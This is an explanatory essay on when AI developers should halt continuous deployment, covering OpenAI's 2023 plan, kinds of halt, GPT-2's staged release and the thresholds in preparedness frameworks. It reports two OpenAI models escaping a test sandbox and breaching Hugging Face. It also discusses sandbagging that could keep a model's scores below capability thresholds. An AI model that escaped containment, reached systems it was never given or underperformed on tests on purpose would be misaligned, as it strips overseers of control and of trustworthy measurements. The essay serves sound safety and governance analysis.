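# When should AI developers stop releasing new models? Misuse, social disruption and unsafe races as reasons to halt continuous deployment

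## The 2023 statement and what halting deployment can mean

Continuous deployment is the practice of releasing successively stronger AI models as a developer builds them, so that the developer and the rest of society learn from each one. OpenAI set out its commitment to the practice in February 2023, in an essay called *Planning for AGI and beyond*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.) OpenAI also wrote that the balance between the upsides and downsides of releasing models could shift at some point, and that "we would significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" if it did. Its examples of downsides were "empowering malicious actors, creating social and economic disruptions, and accelerating an unsafe race".

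OpenAI promised to change its plans, which is weaker than promising to stop. Releasing models a little more slowly might satisfy that promise. The condition also depends on the balance between benefits and harms, so if the benefits of new models grow as fast as the harms, it is never met, however large the harms get. OpenAI did not say how it would measure benefits or harms, how far the balance would have to shift, who would decide that it had shifted, or what would replace continuous deployment.

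Elsewhere in the essay, OpenAI called for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run, judge a model safe to release, or pull a model from use, but it did not say who would write them. It also wanted independent audits before releases and expected that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down "at critical junctures".

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* mocked this kind of promise. He imagined ExxonMobil pledging to do everything environmentalists want, very carefully, once climate change starts to be a real threat. The problem with such a pledge is that the company making it also decides when the threat has become real. OpenAI's essay did say that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, and a precise trigger written in early 2023 might well have aged badly. That excuses OpenAI for not setting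 a numerical threshold, but not for failing to name who would decide, since that required no prediction.

Later documents supply some of the missing detail. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company must have specified safeguards or hold a model back. These thresholds concern what one model can do, not the state of the job market. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote as OpenAI's chief executive that he could imagine periods when the company would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", but again did not say what would start one. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that standards shared by all developers use perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Progress past the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor the model. This measure is meant for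 keeping control of very capable AI and does not cover any of the three harms from the 2023 statement.

### From training to release

A frontier model, one near the limit of what current AI can do, goes through several stages before release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers first collect and clean the training data. They then pre-train a general model, which takes large amounts of data and computing power, and fine-tune it to adjust its behaviour, often with much human labour. They continue to monitor and update the model after release. In practice, the stages overlap and developers go back and forth between them.

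During testing, the developer's own staff and systems also use the model, a stage called internal deployment that outsiders rarely see. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) says this stage usually lasts weeks or months. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch. Outside testers had three weeks with GPT-5, though OpenAI's own testing may have run longer. Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April, for a small group of cybersecurity partners only. It had no plans for a general release, because the model can find and exploit software flaws unknown to the software's makers. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that some models may only ever be used inside the company.

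Developers can use a model internally without releasing it. Delaney and colleagues note that internal models often have access to training systems, security controls and the company's code, and that staff may work with versions that lack the usual safety filters. Stopping a release changes none of this. A developer worried about internal use needs to halt that use itself, and Anthropic has announced a limited halt of this kind. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on making later models more capable.

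### The forms a halt can take

A halt can be any decision to delay, restrict, withdraw or cancel a release, or to pause the training behind it. These measures range roughly from mild to strong.

| Form of halt | What the developer does | Who can still use the model | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Postpones the release | Its own staff | Yes, by releasing |
| Staged access | Gives the model, or its most dangerous functions, to vetted users before or instead of the public | Staff and vetted users | Yes, by widening access; narrowing it again works only while the developer hosts the model |
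| Removal of dangerous functions | Filters outputs, cuts off tools or retrains the model | The public, with fewer functions | Yes, if it keeps the earlier version |
| Rollback | Puts an earlier version back in service | The public, in the older version | Yes |
| Withdrawal | Takes the model off the market | Its own staff | Yes, unless it destroys the model |
| Cancellation | Gives up a planned release | Its own staff | Yes, if it keeps the model |
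| Pause in training | Stops work on the next model | Everyone who already has the current ones | Yes, though it does not get the lost time back |

These can be hard to tell apart in practice. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) the week before its planned launch so that it could run more safety tests, and gave no new date, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Nobody outside the company could have known that week whether this was a delay or a cancellation, though it turned out to be a delay.

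Staged access dates back to at least 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, from smallest to largest, while it and outside partners studied the effects. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, treats this as one of six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and also describes how staging can go wrong. Stability AI first hosted its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

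*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists ways to restrict a model already in use. A developer can block particular users, cap the number of requests per hour, filter dangerous outputs, stop users from retraining the model, or limit how far it can act on its own. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests leaves the underlying ability in place, so a user who gets around the refusal can still use that ability. Rolling back to the previous version may not fix a fault, because that version may share it, so the paper allows for pulling several versions at once.

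A new model is easy to withdraw because little depends on it yet. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days because of fabricated answers. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw models once many other products rely on them, and in some industries a sudden shutdown could itself cause deaths. Switching the model back on would not undo the harm to customers in the meantime.

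OpenAI provided two examples of the stronger kinds of halt in 2026. It halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company had already paused frontier training in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. A pause in training comes last in the table because it delays models that do not exist yet. It may be the mildest halt for customers, since it takes away nothing they already have.

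Every kind of halt after release requires the developer to run the model on its own servers, with users sending requests to it. With an open-weight model, users download the weights (the numbers that training produced) and run their own copies, and the developer cannot shut those copies down. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, written for the model it had delayed, says that determined attackers could retrain the model to get past its refusals, and that OpenAI could not then add safeguards or revoke access. Altman gave the same reason for the delay, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI hits pause on its Meta killer* (2025): "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back".

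Developers can still build in safeguards before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) identifies careful filtering of the training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release. But filtering happens before or during training, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) stresses that developers cannot revise such choices once the weights are public. They also have trouble tracing modified versions as these spread, so they may not learn that something has gone wrong. Any halt to an open-weight model therefore has to come before release, and a halt comes too late for a hosted model once somebody has stolen or leaked its weights.

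### One release, or releasing by default

People who argue about halting deployment often confuse the decision to release a particular model with the policy of releasing new models routinely. OpenAI's 2023 statement is about the policy, whereas the July 2025 delay, the restriction of Mythos Preview and the halt to GPT-6.1 Astra were each about one model.

A developer can withhold one model without changing its deployment policy, or even strengthen the policy afterwards. OpenAI recalls in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it initially withheld GPT-2 out of concern about malicious uses. Altman now calls that concern misplaced and credits it with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", the company's other name for continuous deployment. A developer could also drop the policy and still release many models, each after somebody has made the case for it. The policy determines who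 has to make the case. Under continuous deployment, a finished model is released unless somebody finds a reason to hold it, while under the opposite default it is held until somebody shows that releasing it is safe enough.

The two decisions also call for different evidence. For a single model, the natural test is marginal risk, the harm that its release adds to what would happen anyway, given the models and tools people already have. But if each new model is only slightly more capable than the best one on the market, each adds only slightly to the harm, and a developer could approve twenty in a row and reach a level of harm it would never have accepted in one step. O'Brien and colleagues recognized part of this problem in 2023. They wrote that some bad outcomes, such as job losses in critical industries, take time to develop, and that it wasn't clear whether risk assessments would consider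 the effects of widespread adoption at all.

### The three harms

Empowering malicious actors means giving criminals, terrorists or hostile states an ability they lacked, or making an existing one easier to use. Cybercrime is the clearest example. Underground marketplaces now sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attacker needs, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release published by AAP. The relevant measure for a release decision is uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the other tools they have. Testers can at least try to measure uplift before a model goes out, so this is the harm best suited to a decision about a single release.

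Social and economic disruption is harder to attribute to any one model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has predicted that AI could replace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, according to the investment platform Longport. This is a forecast by the head of a company that sells the technology, but if it is right, the cause would be years of releases by several companies and the decisions of thousands of employers. O'Brien and colleagues count "severe social or economic effects" among the reasons a company might have for shutting a model down, but testing a single model before release would probably not reveal them.

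A release accelerates an unsafe race when rivals respond by cutting their own safety work short to catch up. OpenAI resisted this pressure in September 2026, when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Two months later it wrote of "a real competitive cost" and of making such decisions without knowing whether other developers kept to comparable standards. The short outside testing of GPT-5 could also be a sign of racing, but it is weak evidence because testers may have become faster. A developer can't measure this harm by studying its own model, because the harm comes from what other companies do next.

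People who weigh these harms differently reach different positions. Some would keep releasing models because they think society adapts better to many small steps than to one large one. Others would hold back any model that reaches a stated level of dangerous ability until its safeguards are good enough. A third group thinks a company that slows down alone mostly hands the lead to less careful rivals, so developers should slow down together or not at all. Still others would stop training as well as release, because a model can do damage inside the company that built it. Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but calls such a stop "both infeasible and undesirable."

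## The case for continuing to release

Two independent arguments support continuous deployment. OpenAI argues that society adapts to AI more safely through many small releases than through a few large ones. The other argument is that dangerous abilities will spread whatever one company does, so building defences would do more to limit misuse than holding models back.

### Small steps while the stakes are low

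OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues for putting weaker models into use first to "minimize 'one shot to get it right' scenarios". A mistake with a weak model does limited damage, and the developer, its users and governments can all learn from it. If people first make the same mistake with a very powerful model, they may not get a second try. Releasing weaker models first would also give people time to adapt the economy and pass regulation "while the stakes are relatively low".

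Release also gives developers information, because users, some of them hostile, try things that no test team thinks of. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had disrupted an Iran-linked group that tried to use its model Claude to generate targeting recommendations for US naval forces, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Testers could have checked in advance whether Claude would answer such requests, but only real use could show that somebody was sending them. The drawback is that the group already had access to Claude when Anthropic found out.

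Long gaps between releases would make each step in capability larger. Suppose a company normally releases a stronger model every four months. If it releases nothing for a year but keeps training at the same pace, the public goes straight from the first model to the fourth. This is a good objection to halting releases alone, but a weaker one to pausing training, since the company would then have no stronger models waiting.

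OpenAI restated its case in 2025 in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It now expects AGI to be one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, so in its view the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI used to think that AI could leap suddenly from solving toy problems to changing the world. Developers could then only practise for the leap by treating current models with more caution than they seemed to need.

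In the 2025 post, OpenAI also gives some idea of what might replace continuous deployment, which it had not done in 2023. If a model's risks became unacceptable even given its benefits, OpenAI might limit it to trusted users, run it only in constrained environments, or release technologies that the model had developed instead of the model itself. OpenAI therefore treats public release as the right default while progress stays reasonably smooth, and doesn't claim that it always helps.

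### What happened with GPT-2

OpenAI cites GPT-2, a language model it announced on 14 February 2019, as an example of its older, more cautious approach. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the web. It could continue a prompt with a page or more of coherent prose, though getting a good result often took a few tries, and the text sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

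*Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses of GPT-2 that OpenAI feared: writing misleading news articles, impersonating others online, and mass-producing spam, phishing messages and abusive or fake social media posts. OpenAI withheld the full model, training data and training code, and released a version less than a tenth the size. It called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that few would at first and that the field would use the time to discuss what to do.

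The decision divided researchers. The Gradient, an online magazine, published an open letter urging OpenAI to release the model. It then published a reply. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that weighing misuse before release was the only sustainable path for AI research. The digital-rights group EFF took no side on whether to withhold the model but thought OpenAI had handled the decision badly by hinting at dangers without backing them up. OpenAI released the rest in stages over the following nine months.

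| When (2019) | Parameters in the version released | What else OpenAI provided |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples from all four sizes; access to the two larger versions for partners in AI and security |
| August | 774 million | A technical report and a standard legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

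(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and later corrected them.)

OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported that by August the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell had found that 72% of readers in one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, though a person had picked out some of the better GPT-2 samples. OpenAI thought a detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate to work, but existing methods reached only the low to mid 90s. A 95% accurate detector that erred equally often on human and machine writing would wrongly flag 50,000 of every million genuine posts.

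OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, ending with the full model. Its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported that readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next size down and 6.07 for the one below that. OpenAI took the small increase between the two largest models as a reason to release the full one. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremist groups could retrain GPT-2 to produce propaganda, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Other developers had already released larger models, and OpenAI finished the staged release partly to give the field a complete test case.

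OpenAI saw no wave of fake text from GPT-2 in 2019, which is decent evidence that the model was less useful to spammers than the company had feared. But OpenAI knew this in November because it had spent the previous nine months investigating.

Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2019 announcement and later headed OpenAI's policy research, made a similar point when the company described GPT-2 as a case of outsized caution. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quotes him saying that the release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He said none of it assumed that AGI would arrive suddenly. He worried that the new account set a burden of proof under which people need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" to act, and otherwise "just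 keep shipping".

The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. The February announcement has a lot about spam but doesn't mention a sudden leap to AGI. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the small release as an attempt to buy time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt, which is close to OpenAI's present rationale for iterative deployment. But Brundage's account is a bit too neat on one point, because OpenAI seems to have first withheld the model with no set end date, then turned to iterative deployment within three months. In February it promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and MIT Technology Review reported that it moved to a "staged release" in May. OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), though, makes staging sound like the plan from the start.

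OpenAI also seems to have edited its 2025 account. The blogger Zvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes a version in which the company "didn't release the model", but the current text says it "initially didn't release" it. Zvi thinks the 2019 worries about GPT-2 look silly only in hindsight, and that the point of iterative deployment is to test such worries while the developer can still switch the model off. GPT-2 fits that description less well than he suggests, because people could download each version, so OpenAI could withhold the next one but could not switch off those it had released.

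### Building defences instead

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the second argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model, because whether a request is harmful depends on context the model lacks. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for marketing or phishing. Email filters, browser protections and staff training work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. For biological weapons, the equivalent defence is to screen people who try to buy the materials.

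Narayanan and Kapoor also think that trying to keep powerful models in few hands would fail and make people less safe. The knowledge needed to build them is already widespread, training costs keep falling, and criminals can ignore licensing rules. If many products relied on the same few models, one flaw would expose them all, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Defenders would also lose good tools. Google, for instance, has used language models to help find flaws in open-source software.

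They call their alternative resilience, meaning the capacity of a system to deal with harm. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability once it has spread to a given extent. But the paper presents adaptation as a complement to controls on which models get built and how they spread, so it isn't by itself a reason for a developer to release anything.

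In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, explains why controls on the largest models can't contain misuse for long. She points out that the first model to reach a dangerous ability may need a world-class computing cluster, but the cost of matching it then falls fast. Often within a couple of years, a high-end gaming chip is enough. She calls the period between an ability's appearance in the best models and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. During it, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare, for example by helping power companies fix their security or stockpiling protective equipment for a pandemic.

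Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer: delay an ability's wide availability, or predict the ability earlier. Suppose testers predict an ability six months before any model has it, and downloadable models gain it a year after the first model does. Defenders who act on the prediction get eighteen months to prepare. If the first developer holds its model back for three months, defenders gain time only if this also delays the downloadable models. If rivals are working independently, the downloadable models arrive on the same date, and defenders may have lost three months' use of the best tool unless they had staged access to it.

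Toner's argument therefore only partly supports releasing by default. She favours delaying open releases of new abilities, alongside an urgent effort to prepare. If progress is so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances". She also limits her argument to misuse by people and is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI systems that humans can't control.

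Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI may justify stopping companies from selling dangerous models. They reply that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most, so restrictions can delay access only by that long (a later section examines the length of the lag). They also point to fuzzers, programs that feed software unexpected inputs until something breaks. These have outperformed humans at finding flaws for years, and anyone can download them, but defenders learned to use them well.

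But Kapoor and Narayanan concede that in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites before defenders caught up. They also expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk, and they call government work on resilience underwhelming so far. This is a serious problem for the argument as a reason to release now, because a developer has to consider the defences that hospitals have at the time of release. If the buffer is only a few months long, even a delay of a few weeks could be a useful share of it. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that restricting access might help in the short run.

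Most of their case is also against government coercion. They object to rules that restrict companies' freedom because of speculative harms and that bypass normal lawmaking. Neither objection applies to a company that chooses to hold back its own model, which leaves only their practical argument about whether holding back would achieve anything.

In late September 2026, two prominent opponents of a slowdown made simpler arguments. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called warnings of human extinction "doomsday narratives". The venture capitalist David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, said that caution was warranted but that the warnings were "becoming a panic", and that AI companies should manage any safety risks themselves, as CBS News reports. Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers train on, which is a reason to look for evidence behind Huang's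 remark, and the phrase "doomsday narratives" provides none. Extinction is also not among OpenAI's three harms, so even if he is right about it, his remark doesn't address cybercrime or job losses. Sacks's argument is about who should decide, and companies that manage the risks themselves would still need to know when to stop releasing models.

### Two critics of the 2023 plan

Before publishing *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman sent a draft to Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI far smarter than humans. Soares later posted his comments alongside the draft and the final text. He doubted that releasing weak systems would help with problems where people get only one try, and suspected the idea was a rationalization for continuing the enjoyable work of building stronger models. He expected a sharp change at some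 point, for instance when AI starts improving itself quickly, and didn't think the release schedule of earlier models would smooth it out.

Soares also pointed out that developers can learn from a model in other ways, such as by studying how it works inside. He thought that if progress stopped, researchers would have many years of such work to catch up on. His comments visibly changed the wording. In the draft, the question was how to "avoid" a one-shot scenario, which became "minimize" in the final essay. He had also called the promise to "significantly change our plans" too vague to understand, and the published version adds "around continuous deployment", which narrows the promise but doesn't specify when it applies. Soares mostly states his disagreement without arguing for it, so his comments will be more persuasive to people who already expect a sharp change.

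Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post is more useful here because he works out how OpenAI might reply. He mainly objects that a company gives up nothing today by promising to be careful later, while its current work brings the danger closer. He calls this "burning timeline." Forecasters on Metaculus had moved their date for superintelligence from about 2043 to 2031, which would leave safety researchers eight years instead of twenty, though he suspected the forecasters had overreacted. Even harmless chatbots shorten the time available if they speed up research.

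Alexander then notes that OpenAI's reasoning supports releasing models much more slowly than the company was doing. A real gradualist would release a model, then wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned what they could before releasing another. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot the following February, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months.

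Alexander guessed at three better arguments for going fast. Careful developers might want to keep their lead over rivals now so that they can slow down later, when researchers would have more dangerous models to study. Fast research now might use up the easy efficiency improvements, so that later progress would have to wait for bigger computers and couldn't jump suddenly. And an early scare from a moderately strong model could push governments and companies to act while there was still time. Alexander answered that leads never last, since rivals matched OpenAI's models within months, and that safety researchers already had enough work with existing models. He also doubted that companies would behave more responsibly once the stakes rose. He had no separate answer to the efficiency argument, which is the most serious of the three for anyone who wants to pause training.

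Events in 2026 both support and weaken the case for continuing to release. OpenAI had promised to be more cautious later, and it did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. There was also a scare over the summer, when two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and breached another company, Hugging Face. Amodei then called for a slowdown, Altman endorsed the idea, and politicians in both major US parties backed limits, although President Trump dismissed the danger as a "hoax", according to CBS News. But the breach happened during testing, so people were warned without a public release. This weakens the argument that the world learns about models' dangers through their release.

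### Do lessons from weak models carry over?

OpenAI's case depends on lessons from one model applying to the next, but OpenAI calls such lessons "useful but not definitive" for future systems. Nolan reports that Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Fortune that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases very often and changes little each time. Trager wasn't convinced that OpenAI's successive systems would be that similar.

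GPT-2 offers a small test of how well lessons from one model apply to later ones. OpenAI found that text from larger models was harder to detect and expected the trend to continue, which was useful to know for later models. The lack of misuse was a poor guide to them, and OpenAI wrote at the time that misuse would become more likely as models became more reliable and coherent. GPT-2 had no hacking ability to misuse, so its harmless record was no evidence about that danger. Somebody who concluded from it that fears of misuse are overblown would have been badly prepared for the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview.

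What people learn about other people, such as how scammers operate, how to spot suspicious accounts and which hospitals never install software updates, probably stays useful longer than what they learn about a model's limits, which can go out of date with the next model. Zvi lists several OpenAI releases since GPT-2 that felt like jumps, including GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1. He expects the worst case to be a model that gains a dangerous ability which itself defeats the model's safeguards.

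Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic about control. They argue that a system would have to prove itself in low-stakes work before anyone let it make important decisions. If a robot sent to buy paperclips stole them instead, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. The Hugging Face breach doesn't fit this picture well, since nobody gave those models access to the company. They took it. *AI is not normal technology* raises a broader objection: impacts may arrive gradually at first, but it doesn't follow that AI will go on behaving like earlier technologies. (It still thinks their policy conclusions may be right, because slowing down would weaken defences while adversaries speed up.)

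Still, the breach was survivable and people learned from it, which is some evidence for OpenAI's expectation that dangers will appear in milder forms first. It can't settle the disagreement with Soares, whose prediction is about much more capable systems.

Zvi supports iterative deployment for now, but only if developers use it partly to work out when to stop. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in August 2019, when it wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could change its plan to release the full model. It then waited about three months before releasing it. Solaiman estimates that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. A developer that releases its next model before researchers finish studying the last one won't have their full findings when it decides whether to release.

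## The case for stopping at capability thresholds

A developer that decides case by case whether to hold back a model usually decides under pressure, because it has already paid for the training, customers are waiting, and a rival may be about to launch. Supporters of capability thresholds want the developer to write the rule earlier, before it knows which model the rule will affect. Under such a rule, the developer does not release a model that can do X if safeguard Y is missing. Models that can't do X are released as usual, so the rule is compatible with continuous deployment most of the time.

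*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes what a complete rule would contain. The developer first states how much risk it will accept. It then sets one threshold for a measure of danger, such as a score on a hacking test, and another for a measure of how well its safeguards work. If a model reaches the first threshold, the safeguards must reach the second. If they don't, the developer pauses development or deployment until they do.

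OpenAI's argument for small releases depends on people being able to learn from mistakes. Aviation and nuclear power learned much of their safety practice from accidents. Stelling and colleagues doubt that AI developers can do the same, because some AI accidents could be irreversible or global, and dangerous abilities may appear before anyone has built safeguards against them. They want developers to choose safeguards in advance and leave a safety margin below the dangerous level of capability.

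A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that links capability thresholds to safeguards and to decisions about training and release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is one example.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

In December 2023, ten months after its statement on continuous deployment, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023). It covered four kinds of risk and defined low, medium, high and critical levels for each. In cybersecurity, a model rated medium would let a skilled attacker do key tasks more than twice as fast. A model rated high could find and exploit valuable flaws in well-defended systems without human help. A model rated critical could do this for flaws of every severity "across all software projects", or could invent and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI called these levels speculative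 and expected to revise them.

Testers were to score each model twice, first without safeguards and then with them. To capture the worst case, the first score also covered versions that OpenAI had deliberately trained for the misuse in question. OpenAI could release a model only if its score with safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was high or lower.

If a model scored high for cybersecurity without safeguards, OpenAI's 2023 rule required the company to protect the weights against theft and withhold the model until safeguards lowered the score to medium. Training the model to refuse harmful requests might lower the score enough, but so might limiting access to trusted users, which OpenAI listed as a possible safeguard. Even this rule could therefore lead to staged access instead of a full halt, and OpenAI described pausing as "the last resort".

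OpenAI also said who would decide, which it had not done in its February statement. A Preparedness team would run the tests and report each month to a Safety Advisory Group of people from across the company. The group would recommend what to do, the chief executive or a delegate would decide, and the board could reverse the decision. But the chief executive could act without the advisory group, which OpenAI explicitly said had no power to "filibuster".

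OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced a simpler version in April 2025.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks with thresholds | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical threats; AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High and Critical |
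| Before release | The score with safeguards must be medium or lower | For a High or Critical model, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| During development | The score with safeguards must be high or lower | For a Critical model, safeguards must meet the same standard before release and during development |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | OpenAI's leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation |

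High now means a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical means it could create new ones. A Critical model needs safeguards during development because it could do damage before release, for example if somebody stole it or it attacked other systems on its own.

The biggest change is how OpenAI decides whether its safeguards are good enough. In 2023, a model with safeguards had to fit a written description of what a medium model could do. Since 2025, the advisory group has judged whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This standard is more flexible, but outsiders can't easily tell when OpenAI has broken it. OpenAI partly made up for this by promising Safeguards Reports, which explain how it designed and tested its protections. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

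The 2025 version introduced five criteria for deciding which risks to track. A risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". "Net new" presumably rules out harms that people can already cause just as easily without the model. The last criterion rules out harms that develop slowly enough to correct, so gradual job losses would probably not qualify.

Requiring that a risk be measurable makes sense, since nobody can enforce a threshold without a test. But some risks that are hard to measure could also make the tests for other risks unreliable. In 2025 OpenAI listed sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) and undermining safeguards as research topics because they did not yet meet its criteria. A model that was good at sandbagging could score below the cyberattack threshold even though it was able to cross it.

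OpenAI dropped its threshold for persuasion in 2025 and moved the risk to other policies, such as limits on political campaigning. It brought the risk back as "harmful manipulation" in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and EU law. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and sets no levels for it. It thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That is reasonable for influence campaigns, but it leaves no point at which persuasion alone would stop a release.

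### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, whereas a risk threshold sets how likely a harm must be to be unacceptable. Under a risk threshold, for example, a developer might refuse to release a model that raises the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that risk thresholds are more principled but harder to apply reliably. It recommends that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

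Capability thresholds are more practical for developers than risk thresholds because capabilities are easier to measure. Developers can test in a laboratory whether a model can break into a hardened browser. To estimate the resulting risk, they would also need to know how many criminals will get access to the model, how fast companies will fix their software, and what attackers could have done with other tools. Small errors in each of these guesses could together change the risk estimate by a factor of ten or more.

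How dangerous a capability is depends partly on the world around it. If every hospital updated its software, a model capable of hacking would do less harm but would still be over the threshold. More seriously, a model just under the threshold might do great harm if defences were weaker than the developer assumed. A capability threshold therefore needs to be backed by reasoning about how much harm the capability would cause, which developers rarely publish.

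OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts a harm as severe if a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI says it also estimates the probability of such harms but doesn't give the highest probability it would accept. That limit matters because a one-in-ten chance of such an incident would call for a very different decision than a one-in-a-million chance.

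OpenAI treats uncertain test results cautiously. It takes a model's measured ability as a lower bound, because users may later find better prompts or tools. It has also treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule out that they had. This caution will sometimes delay a harmless model, but it makes OpenAI less likely to overlook a dangerous one.

For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares the help a model gives a novice with the help available from 2021 tools. Because this baseline is fixed, small increases in risk from one model to the next can't add up unnoticed. But a model may cross the threshold even if several rivals already offer the same help, in which case holding it back would prevent little harm.

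Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework grew out of the same if-then idea. Anthropic's early versions grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model that crossed a capability threshold needed the next level's protections against misuse and theft of its weights. Google DeepMind defined separate Critical Capability Levels for each kind of risk and planned tests to detect when a model was approaching one. Both companies have since revised their policies, and a company that can rewrite its thresholds at any time is less bound by them than the word "threshold" suggests.

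### How firm the promises are

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI checked what these policies commit companies to. They assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each of the 780 resulting judgments, they recorded a score, supporting quotations and a suggested improvement.

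Anthropic scored highest of the twelve companies, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governing risk (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risk (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
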